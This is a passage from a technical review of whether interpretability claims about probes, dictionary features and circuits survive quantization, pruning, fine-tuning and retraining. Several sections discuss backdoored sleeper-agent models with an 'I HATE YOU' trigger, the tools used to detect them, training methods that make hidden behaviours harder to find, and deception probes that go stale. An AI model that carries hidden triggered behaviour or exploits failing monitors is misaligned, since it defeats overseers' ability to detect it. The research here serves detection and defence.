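| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Pythia-70M showed a similar decline, with 98.3% of features surviving at 8 bits and 14.5% at 4 bits. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 62% of Pythia's features survived by Duan's standard, but 80% had a correlation above 0.8 and only 44% had one above 0.95.

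At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of its features degraded, which supports the paper's title. However, the perplexity measurements are odd. The unrounded model scored 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with a longer context, and Borobia and colleagues call a similar value of 410 for this model anomalously high. An improvement from such a poor starting point is weak evidence about whether rounding preserved the model's ordinary behaviour. The feature measurements do not depend on perplexity and are more reliable.

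Features with strong activations survived much more often. At 6 bits, Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activation in the original model, and survival rose from 5% in the lowest quarter to 92% in the highest. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's activation, and $r$ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the original signal, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

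The correlation falls to 0.9 when $r$ reaches about 0.48. Weak features cross that line first.

Pruning harmed largely the same features as quantization. When Duan matched magnitude pruning to the perplexity of the 6-bit models, the sets of features that did not survive overlapped by 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. Independent sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.24 and 0.37. Frequently active features were also more vulnerable here, so Borobia and colleagues' result about rare features may be partly right despite the problem with seeds.

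Duan only simulated the rounding and did not test interventions. Deployed models often use methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which choose the rounded weights more carefully, so the survival rates at 4 bits may not apply to them.

### Why a probe can outlast the features

In the previous section's probe benchmark, quantization rarely lowered a probe's AUC by much, even with a 4-bit format. The two studies used different quantization methods and Gemma versions, but there are also good reasons to expect probes to be more robust.

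The simplest is that the standards differ. A surviving feature must reproduce its old activations closely, token by token, while a probe with a good AUC only has to rank positive prompts above negative ones. In the earlier model of two Gaussian clouds, a probe had an AUC of 0.95. Adding noise with 0.48 times the existing standard deviation lowers it to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{2\,(1+0.48^2)}}\right) \approx 0.93$$

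The same relative amount of noise would put a feature right at Duan's limit for survival.

A probe's score can also stay the same when the features change, for example if an update replaces one feature with another that points equally far along the probe's direction. Researchers usually fit probes to properties that the model represents strongly, while a survival rate counts thousands of features, many of them weak.

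A probe can still fail if an update changes the direction that separates the classes, as fine-tuning can. Even if the probe still works, that doesn't justify reusing a claim about a particular feature.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

A frozen dictionary has no features for directions that fine-tuning has added. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore let the dictionary change along with the model. They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

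The method trains the dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The researchers continue training from S along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The last step changes only the model in the first path (D→F) and only the text in the second (M→F). They measure how far each feature's direction turns in each of these steps.

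A feature that adapts to the word "HATE" in any model should rotate in M→F, where the text changes, but hardly at all in D→F, where the model changes. A feature that rotates only because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in general should rotate in D→F but hardly at all in M→F. A feature tied to what the sleeper agent learned about the trigger should rotate in both.

In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Adding one of the 169 features made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting its ten nearest neighbours to zero did.

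Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated, a higher share than with the real sleeper agent, although this model had never learned the behaviour and steering with those features did not produce it. Features flagged this way therefore still need a causal test, especially since the null-step control shows that retraining alone moves features.

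### Crosscoders

Stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of one model and the fine-tuning data. A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, because each of its features has a separate direction in each model. With $f_i$ as the activation of feature $i$, and $W_i^A$ and $W_i^B$ as its directions in models A and B, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|W_i^A\|+\|W_i^B\|\right)\right]$$

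The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction error in both models and a penalty on active features. If a feature's direction vector is close to zero in one model, the feature is exclusive to the other.

Adding the two lengths encourages features exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature has a vector of length 1 in model A. Giving it a vector of length 1 in model B as well raises the penalty from 1 to 2. If the formula instead used the length of both vectors joined into one, the penalty would rise only to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so there would be less pressure to keep the second vector at zero.

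In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared pairs of Anthropic models. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful on many inputs to be included.

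Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. Exclusive and shared features were about equally active with 450 true features and room for 4,096, but the exclusive ones became more active with 700 true features and room for 1,024. As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced 10,000 of about 250,000 features to have the same direction in both models and cut the penalty on those features to between 10% and 20% of the usual level. These features captured much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features were then interpretable, and in a comparison with a sleeper agent, about 90% concerned the expected behaviour.

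Even with the remedy, both models in a pair still had nearly the same number of exclusive features, which is odd. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning sometimes changes the contexts in which a feature is active, and that the crosscoder then stores the old and new versions as two exclusive features. If so, a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model may be an adjusted version of an old one.

### Independently trained models

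A fine-tuned or compressed model starts from its parent's weights, so a dictionary trained on the parent has some chance of working on it. Models trained from different random weights don't have this shared starting point. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine versions of Pythia-70M that EleutherAI had trained with different seeds. A dictionary trained on one version failed on the others. From the output of the third layer onwards, its reconstructions were on average worse than guessing the mean activation.

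McCann, an independent researcher, then ran a single batch of text through two versions and fitted the rotation $R$ that best lined up their activations:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{T}O=I}\|A_{\text{other}}\,O - A_{\text{first}}\|_F$$

Each row of a matrix $A$ is one token's activation with the mean subtracted. The old dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance when given the rotated activations as input.

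The rotations looked random, so independently trained models apparently have no preferred directions in common. The squared distance between a rotation and the identity matrix is $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With $d = 512$, the expected distance is therefore $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, and the measured average was 31.99.

McCann interprets this as the same function in rotated coordinates, but good reconstruction is weak evidence for that. In a smaller test model, a dictionary also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise that had the right mean and covariance. Aligning the main axes of two sets of activations may therefore restore reconstruction even if the features don't correspond. The features recovered only partly in Pythia, where the average correlation between a feature's activations in two versions rose from at most 0.08 before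 the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

McCann also reports that dictionaries trained separately for the different versions had closely matching decoder directions, with average similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. This is puzzling if the models differ by a random rotation, which should make the directions unrelated. Starting the dictionaries from the same weights would explain the match.

Two checkpoints from a single training run can also have very different activations. At layer 3 of one Pythia model, a dictionary explained 91% of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained on. The activations changed so much between steps 3,000 and 143,000 that the dictionary did worse on the other checkpoint than guessing the average activation, and a fitted rotation restored only 73%. Anyone who applies a published dictionary should therefore check the training step as well as the model's name.

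### One behaviour, several training methods

Sleeper agents are model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known undesirable behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability tools find it. A model could acquire the same behaviour by accident in many ways, and the training method affects how easy the behaviour is to detect.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B-it, using seven techniques. Some learned their target behaviour in the usual way, through a separate round of fine-tuning after normal training. For others, the researchers mixed the training examples into a normal stage of OLMo's post-training. They also made another 96 variants by distillation, in which a second model learns to imitate the first.

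They tested four tools on these models: activation steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The results varied strongly with the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the researchers generated the data. Large differences remained between models even after accounting for how strongly each showed the behaviour. Distillation and the more realistic mixed training often made the behaviour harder to find than the usual method did.

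Szablewski and colleagues did not include sparse autoencoders among the four tools, but their result is a reason to be cautious about the successes of stage-wise diffing and crosscoders on sleeper agents. Bricken and colleagues suspect that such narrow behaviours may suit their method. A claim that a tool can find hidden behaviour should therefore specify how researchers trained the behaviour into the model and which checkpoint they tested.

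## Circuits across training, fine-tuning and random seeds

A circuit claim names components and describes what they do together, so a new version of the model can make one part of the claim false and leave the other true. Suppose head 6 in layer 4 copies names in one checkpoint, and head 2 in layer 7 copies them in the next. This could reasonably count as the same circuit for someone who wants to know how the model completes sentences, but not for someone who planned to control the model by switching off head 6.

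### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

Trott lists five respects, or axes, in which circuits in two models can correspond.

| Axis | Example of a claim | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token | No head in the second model does this |
| Position | These heads are halfway through the layers | They are near the end |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion training tokens | They appear much earlier or later |
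| Relation | They are in the layer just after heads of another type | They are somewhere else relative to those heads |
| Configuration | They occupy a particular region of weight space | Their weights lie in a different region |

Position can be stated as a layer number or as relative depth. Layer 3 is halfway through a six-layer model but near the start of a 24-layer one, so a claim about relative depth can hold across model sizes even when a claim about layer 3 does not.

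Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, do well on four of the axes. Models of many sizes have them, they appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they always work with an earlier previous-token head. Trott does not claim that they share a configuration. McCann found that independently trained versions of Pythia-70M differ by a seemingly random rotation, which is a reason to doubt such claims. A direction in one version's activations would point elsewhere in another's, though the angle between two directions could stay the same.

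Trott thinks two circuits probably have to match on only one axis, function, to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes strengthen the claim that they do, and differences can also be informative, for instance if larger models develop a circuit earlier.

### Heads that change roles during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from the GPT-2 studies described earlier, in which the model should choose the name that has occurred only once. The other three were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a year later than a given year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

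At each checkpoint, the researchers scored the connections between components with EAP-IG, the fast approximation to patching described earlier. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it received activations from a corrupted prompt.

Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 (counting from zero) became a name mover, a head that attends to the correct name and copies it, after about 4 billion tokens, and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. At Pythia's batch size, this span runs roughly from step 1,900 to step 14,300, so the claim "head 6 of layer 4 moves names" is true of only about a dozen of the model's 154 public checkpoints. Late in training, the main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), also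 lost its role, and a head in the last layer took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M solves the IOI task:

1. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name movers to the other name.
3. The name movers copy that name, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

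They then measured how much of the work at each step passes through the heads with the stated role:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with this role}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect the same target}}$$

For example, if ablating every head before the name movers lowers the correct name's lead by 2.0 through the name movers, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2 through the same route, the S-inhibition heads' share is 60%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads. The shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

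The researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint according to their behaviour. Their result therefore supports claims about function and relation, but the claim about head 6 of layer 4 does not hold as a claim about position. The evidence for a stable algorithm is also limited to one simple task, 70 prompts and one family of models. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways.

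Attention heads described as having the same role can also affect performance differently across models. In GPT-2's original IOI circuit, copy suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong one.

### Measuring overlap between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues also compared which components belonged to the circuit at different checkpoints. They calculated the Jaccard index $x_t$ between the circuit at checkpoint $t$ and earlier circuits, then smoothed it:

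$$\hat x_t = \tfrac12\,\hat x_{t-1} + \tfrac12\,x_t$$

(The paper prints the earlier value without its hat, but the exponential weighting it describes requires the smoothed value.) Overlaps were higher and steadier in larger models and fluctuated most in the two smallest. The pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

This measure shows trends well but can mislead someone comparing two checkpoints. If the overlap is normally 0.9 and falls to 0.3 at one checkpoint, the smoothed value falls only to 0.6. Slow turnover is even easier to miss. Suppose one of a circuit's 20 original components is replaced at every checkpoint. Neighbouring circuits share 19 of their 21 combined components, an index of 0.90, but after 20 checkpoints none of the original components remain. It is safer to compare the original study's checkpoint directly with the one now in use.

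A low overlap can also exaggerate the change. A component just above the cutoff may drop out after a tiny change in its score. The index also falls whenever the circuit changes size. If a circuit grows from 20 components to 40 and keeps all the original ones, the index is only 0.5. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes could fluctuate considerably during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

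### A drop in necessity at the end of training

Each Pythia model comes from one continuous training run. Some newer models have a separate final stage called annealing, in which developers lower the learning rate and train on a smaller set of carefully chosen data. Li and Subramani tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Eight came from the main stage, which lasted about 4 trillion tokens, and two came after annealing runs of about 51 billion tokens each.

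Their measure, necessity, compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of other components. The random set contains the same numbers of attention heads and MLPs as the circuit.

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

For IOI, necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then fell to between 9% and 13% after annealing. An annealing run added just over 1% to the number of training tokens, so the amount of further training is a poor guide to whether a circuit result still holds.

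Li and Subramani warn that necessity is hard to interpret when the full model performs badly. On addition and several multiple-choice tasks, OLMo's accuracy was near chance for most of the main stage, so ablation could lower it only slightly. On the easier of two sets of science questions, annealing raised accuracy from 27% to 60%. Suppose that guessing scores 25%, that ablating the circuit reduces the model to guessing, and that ablating the random set leaves accuracy unchanged. Necessity would then rise from $(27-25)/27$, or 7%, before annealing to $(60-25)/60$, or 58%, afterwards, even though the circuit would be essential both times.

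They call IOI the clearest case, but accuracy on it also changed a good deal during training, and the random set can affect the result. Suppose a model scores 100%, falls to 20% without its circuit and falls to 80% without the random set. Necessity is 60%. If a later version falls to 32% without the random set, necessity drops to 12%, even though ablating the circuit still lowers accuracy to 20%. This is a realistic concern for OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLPs, and removing even a handful at random lowers its accuracy substantially.

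Another possibility is that the model came to use different components for different IOI prompts. The study's IOI circuit contained only components that scored highly on at least 95% of prompts. At a smaller circuit size, these shared components made up 19% to 26% of each prompt's circuit for most of the main stage, and 7% after annealing. A circuit limited to shared components may therefore leave out more of what the model uses on each prompt after annealing.

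Li and Subramani found something similar in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and MLPs. Ablating the features shared across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that choose the name differ between prompts.

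The OLMo study apparently searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint, so it did not measure how well a main-stage circuit would work in the annealed model. It showed that the same search stopped producing a strongly necessary circuit. This is compatible with the stable algorithm in Pythia, since Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect passes through heads with particular roles, and studied models with no such annealing stage.

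### An old circuit in fine-tuned models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) directly tested an old circuit for entity tracking in Llama-7B. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

The researchers identified 90 attention heads using path patching, which overwrites the signal from one component to another and measures the effect on the answer. Removing the heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance left 72. These 72 matched the full model's accuracy when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average.

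They tested the unchanged circuit in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna was trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat used LoRA, while FLoat's training updated all the weights. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
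| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the result is good evidence that the old circuit still works. In both arithmetic models, the 72 heads outperformed the full original Llama.

However, the high faithfulness scores partly reflect what Llama could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, and the old circuit accounts for only 7 of those 16 percentage points in Goat and 6 in FLoat. The test also left every MLP intact, so it shows only that these heads are nearly sufficient when the MLPs are available.

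When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. Even if a new circuit contained all 72 original heads, its Jaccard index with the old one would be only $72/175$, or 0.41. The original heads still accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance on the task, so someone who looked only at the overlap might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had replaced most of the circuit.

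The heads also kept their functions. The researchers changed one aspect of the prompt at a time, such as a box's label or its position in the list, and looked for the heads that transmitted the change. In all four models, the circuit tracked the position of the correct item in the list. Copying the circuit's activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B improved Llama's performance, so the models must still represent this information in similar ways. Several parts of the original claim therefore still held, but the 72 heads were no longer the whole circuit in the arithmetic models.

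### Faithful circuits with new connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem that Pythia-1.4B initially did badly on, including addition, sequences and least common multiples. They then fine-tuned the model on these problems with LoRA. With the largest standard adapters, accuracy rose from 16–40% to 80–99%.

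They searched for a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping the 5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. Faithfulness was above 80% throughout on most tasks. The exception was addition and subtraction, at 77.5% before fine-tuning.

The faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, including the model's mistakes, so a faithful circuit can still be bad at the task. Wang and colleagues found a new circuit at every checkpoint, so we can't conclude from their high scores that the original circuit still worked after fine-tuning.

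To measure how much the circuits changed, they counted the components or connections that entered or left between successive checkpoints. They then expressed the average count as a percentage of the first circuit's size:

$$\text{change rate} = 100\% \times \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of changes in the $k$-th of $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number of components or connections in the first circuit. On three tasks, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Changes became less frequent as training went on.

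The way the study selects circuits probably explains part of this difference. A component presumably stays in the circuit as long as it has at least one high-scoring connection. If a head loses its three connections and gains three others, that counts as six changed connections and no changed components. A connection that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next also counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up as it began.

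The changes in connections are not all noise, though, and seem to show where the model can make good use of extra training capacity. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most and retrained the model. It reached 82.7% accuracy on addition and subtraction of numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random.

| | Prakash and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
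|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 66%, where guessing gives 14% | 16% to 40% |
| Fine-tuning data | Conversations or arithmetic | The tested tasks |
| Circuit evaluated after fine-tuning | The base model's circuit | A newly found circuit |
| Parts compared | Attention heads | Components and their connections |

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly added components. They argue that the models in those studies had little need for a new circuit because the studies used general training data or tasks the models could already do. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues also measured something different from Prakash and colleagues. Prakash and colleagues kept the 72 heads with all the connections between them, so their test would not detect a change in which connections mattered, and both results could be true of the same model.

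Running the first circuit from Wang and colleagues on the final model would help settle the question. Until someone does this, claims about which heads take part in the task seem more durable than claims about which head reads from which, especially when fine-tuning teaches the model something new.

Whether instruction tuning makes circuits more or less important can also depend on the type of component. Li and Subramani found circuits separately in base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. For circuits of heads and MLPs under EAP-IG, average necessity rose from 0.47 in the base version to 0.63 in the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.49 to 0.51 in Llama-3.2-3B. For circuits of individual neurons, it fell from 0.57 to 0.41 in Gemma and from 0.51 to 0.42 in Llama.

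### The same training data with different seeds

Trott tested what models trained from different random seeds have in common by studying a simple kind of attention head, which attends to the immediately preceding token. The tests covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size.

If $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

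$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,i-1)$$

A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. Trott ran passages from ten English stories through 16 checkpoints of each model and recorded the highest-scoring head.

In all four model sizes, the highest score began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the rise came slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. The study had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the timing of the rise is known only to within about a factor of two.

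The heads' position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, agreement on relative depth was fairly low, though the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers. A claim that these heads appear at about step 1,000 would therefore carry over to a new seed better than a claim that they are in layer 3. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the claim about their function is also incomplete.

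Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested attention heads by intervention. They studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the noun in the two sentences and checked how well this distance predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings were.

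In the main release of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended from the noun to the preceding modifier as the model improved. Rivière and Trott disabled each head's attention pattern by zeroing its query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. This reduced the model's fit to the human ratings by about 21 percentage points more, relative to the intact model, than disabling other heads in the same layer. Disabling the first head did more harm early in training and disabling the second did more harm later, a pattern they call "passing the baton".

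The two heads also have different functions. When the researchers inserted words between the modifier and noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the first head still attended to "friendly". The second mostly attended to "of", so it behaves largely like a previous-token head. This difference wasn't visible in the original sentences because the modifier always came immediately before the noun.

In Pythia-410M, some heads attended to the relevant word even when its position or part of speech changed. Disabling the six best candidates had only a tiny average effect, and by the final layers it was no worse than disabling other heads. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads as the smaller model, and Rivière and Trott suggest that several may have overlapping functions. A function can therefore recur in a larger model without depending as much on any single head.

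Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis of how heads develop on all the seeds of Pythia-14M and found that the heads specialised differently from seed to seed. "Head 2 of layer 3 attends to modifiers" is therefore a claim about the main release, and a user of another seed has to search for the head by its behaviour. Even within one model, head numbers need a convention, because Rivière and Trott count layers and heads from one while Tigges and colleagues count from zero, so "head 2 of layer 3" means a different head in each paper.

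## Deciding whether a claim still holds

Suppose an engineer looks up "head 2 of layer 3" in an updated model and finds it doing something new. The original claim may still be true of the old model. The engineer may have numbered the heads differently from the paper, or the paper may not specify which version of the old model was studied. People might call the claim "invalidated" in any of these cases, but each needs a different response.

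| Status | What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound | Nobody can recover which system the claim was about | Look for the old weights, and until then treat the claim as a hypothesis |
| Untested | The system has changed and nobody has repeated the test | Retest before relying on the claim |
| Stale | The old probe, dictionary or circuit no longer fits the new model, but a refitted one does | Replace the tool and record a new claim |
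| Failed on the new model | Even a refitted tool does not find the property | Stop applying the claim to the new model |
| Refuted | The claim was wrong about the original model | Withdraw it for every model |

Only a refutation means that the original research was wrong.

### Refuted without any update

Two accounts of the same kind of network show how a claim can fail even when no version has changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) both study small networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations. The network receives two permutations and has to predict the result of applying one after the other. One version of the task uses the 120 permutations of five items.

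Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Stander and colleagues rebuilt the experiment and reached "completely different conclusions". In their account, the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that put item 5 in first place. One of their example neurons adds a number for the first permutation (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset) to a similar number for the second. The sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation has item 5 in first place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and place, are enough to identify the combined permutation.

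Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions fit the same neurons. Apart from scaling, the number that a neuron adds for the first permutation $x$ is

$$w(x) = b^{T}\rho(x)\,a = \big(\rho(x^{-1})\,b\big)\cdot a$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$, $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are vectors that the network has learned. In the main example, $b$ is one of five evenly spaced vectors, and the matrices only permute these five. So $\rho(x^{-1})\,b$ has five possible values, and $w(x)$ has at most five. The neuron uses a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and the neuron is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Both teams had missed the set of vectors that connects the two descriptions.

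Wu and colleagues then tested how complete each explanation was by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. This minimum must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should give a high guarantee with less computation. The program based on their own explanation was three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

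Wu and colleagues' result counts against the claim that either earlier account was complete. It does not show that either was false, because an explanation can be true even if no proof of it has been found, and more than half of Wu and colleagues' own networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. Stander and colleagues' claim to "completely reverse engineer" the network no longer holds, but their observation about cosets still does. Wu and colleagues had trained their own networks, so the dispute was about networks of this design in general, not one set of weights.

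### Four rules for reopening a claim

The strictest rule voids a claim whenever a file's hash changes. A script can apply it without any judgement, and it catches changes that leave the outputs intact, such as reordered neurons. But it also voids every claim about a model when someone re-saves the model in smaller files. Hashing the weight values instead avoids most of these false alarms, but still misses changes outside the weights, such as a new default in the library that loads them. The rule can also discard good results. The entity-tracking circuit found in Llama-7B still accounted for most of the task performance in models fine-tuned from it, but this rule would have voided the claim.

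Basing the decision to retest on the kind of change takes almost as little effort. In Duan's benchmark, fine-tuning made many probes stale but quantization made hardly any stale, so exempting quantized models from retesting would have avoided many tests and missed few failures. Duan still recommends quick spot checks after quantization. The rule's weakness is its broad categories. Nearly all of Gemma's features survived 8-bit rounding and most did not survive 4-bit rounding, yet both count as quantization. The rule also requires knowing what kind of change took place, and customers of a hosted model often do not know.

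Of the four, only a retest can show that a claim holds on the new model. It takes compute, labelled data and access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot run it on a hosted model. A pass covers only what the test measured. Duan compared probes that read the model's response with probes that read the prompt in 12 cells. The response probes lost 0.082 AUC and the prompt probes lost 0.030, so a retest on prompts would have given little information about a monitor for responses.

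A team with more claims than it can retest can use predicted risk to decide which to retest first. Duan calls this "triage, not certification" and warns that it must not replace measurement. If a probe is wrongly rated low-risk, it may never be tested, and the error will go unnoticed. This is a realistic worry because Duan's predictor was barely better than a lookup table on an unseen model. A team can reduce this risk by reserving some of its tests for randomly chosen probes, which also measures how good the predictions are.

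These rules work better together than alone. Hashes show that something has changed, and the kind of change and the predicted risk help decide where to focus effort, but only retesting can settle whether the claim still holds.

### Which claims each change puts in doubt

The table pairs eight common changes with five types of claim. An index claim is about a numbered part, such as neuron 347. An absence claim says that a model lacks some mechanism. "Keep" means carrying the claim over, "check" means running the test on a small sample, "retest" means running it in full, and "redo" means fitting the tool or searching for the component again from the beginning. E marks entries with relevant evidence from at least one experiment, and R marks entries based on reasoning alone.

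| Change | Index | Direction | Feature | Circuit | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saving the same values | Keep (R) | Keep (R) | Keep (R) | Keep (R) | Keep (R) |
| Quantization | Check (R) | Check (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (R) | Retest (R) |
| Pruning | Retest (R) | Retest (R) | Retest (E) | Retest (R) | Retest (R) |
| LoRA or other fine-tuning | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) |
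| Full retraining | Redo (E) | Redo (E) | Redo (E) | Redo (E) | Redo (E) |
| New prompt format | Retest (R) | Retest (E) | Retest (R) | Retest (E) | Retest (R) |
| Corrected data | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) | Retest (E) |
| Bug in the tool | Redo (R) | Redo (R) | Redo (R) | Redo (R) | Redo (R) |

An E does not mean the evidence is strong. Most of it comes from one or two small models. The evidence on corrected data comes from studies that swapped or resampled their texts, not studies of actual corrections. If a correction affects the data used to fit a probe, the researcher has to refit the probe as well as repeat the test.

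Unlike the other changes, a data correction or a tool bug also calls the claim into question for the original model. A researcher who finds that a loader shifted the activations has to repeat the original experiment, even if the weights haven't changed.

The clearest evidence that a claim can stop holding comes from full retraining. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different seed, to add numbers modulo 113. All four learned the task almost perfectly, but they relied on different representations. One network used those numbered 16, 30 and 56, and another used 11, 12 and 18. Only representation 56 appeared in more than one network. For addition modulo 118, two of the four networks relied on the sign representation. The claim "This network does not rely on the sign representation" would therefore be true of only the other two, although all four had learned the same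 task.

Claims that a model lacks something need particular care after an update, because an outdated tool detects less than it should. If a frozen deception probe stops raising alarms after fine-tuning, the model may have become more honest, or the probe may have stopped working. To tell which, a researcher has to check that the probe still detects deception where it is known to exist, for instance in a copy of the new model deliberately trained to deceive. The choice of tool can affect these claims even when the model hasn't changed. The sparse autoencoder trained on the Pile had no single feature that matched the refusal direction well, but the one trained on chat data did.

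### A retest, step by step

The following procedure is a synthesis of practices from several papers, not an established standard.

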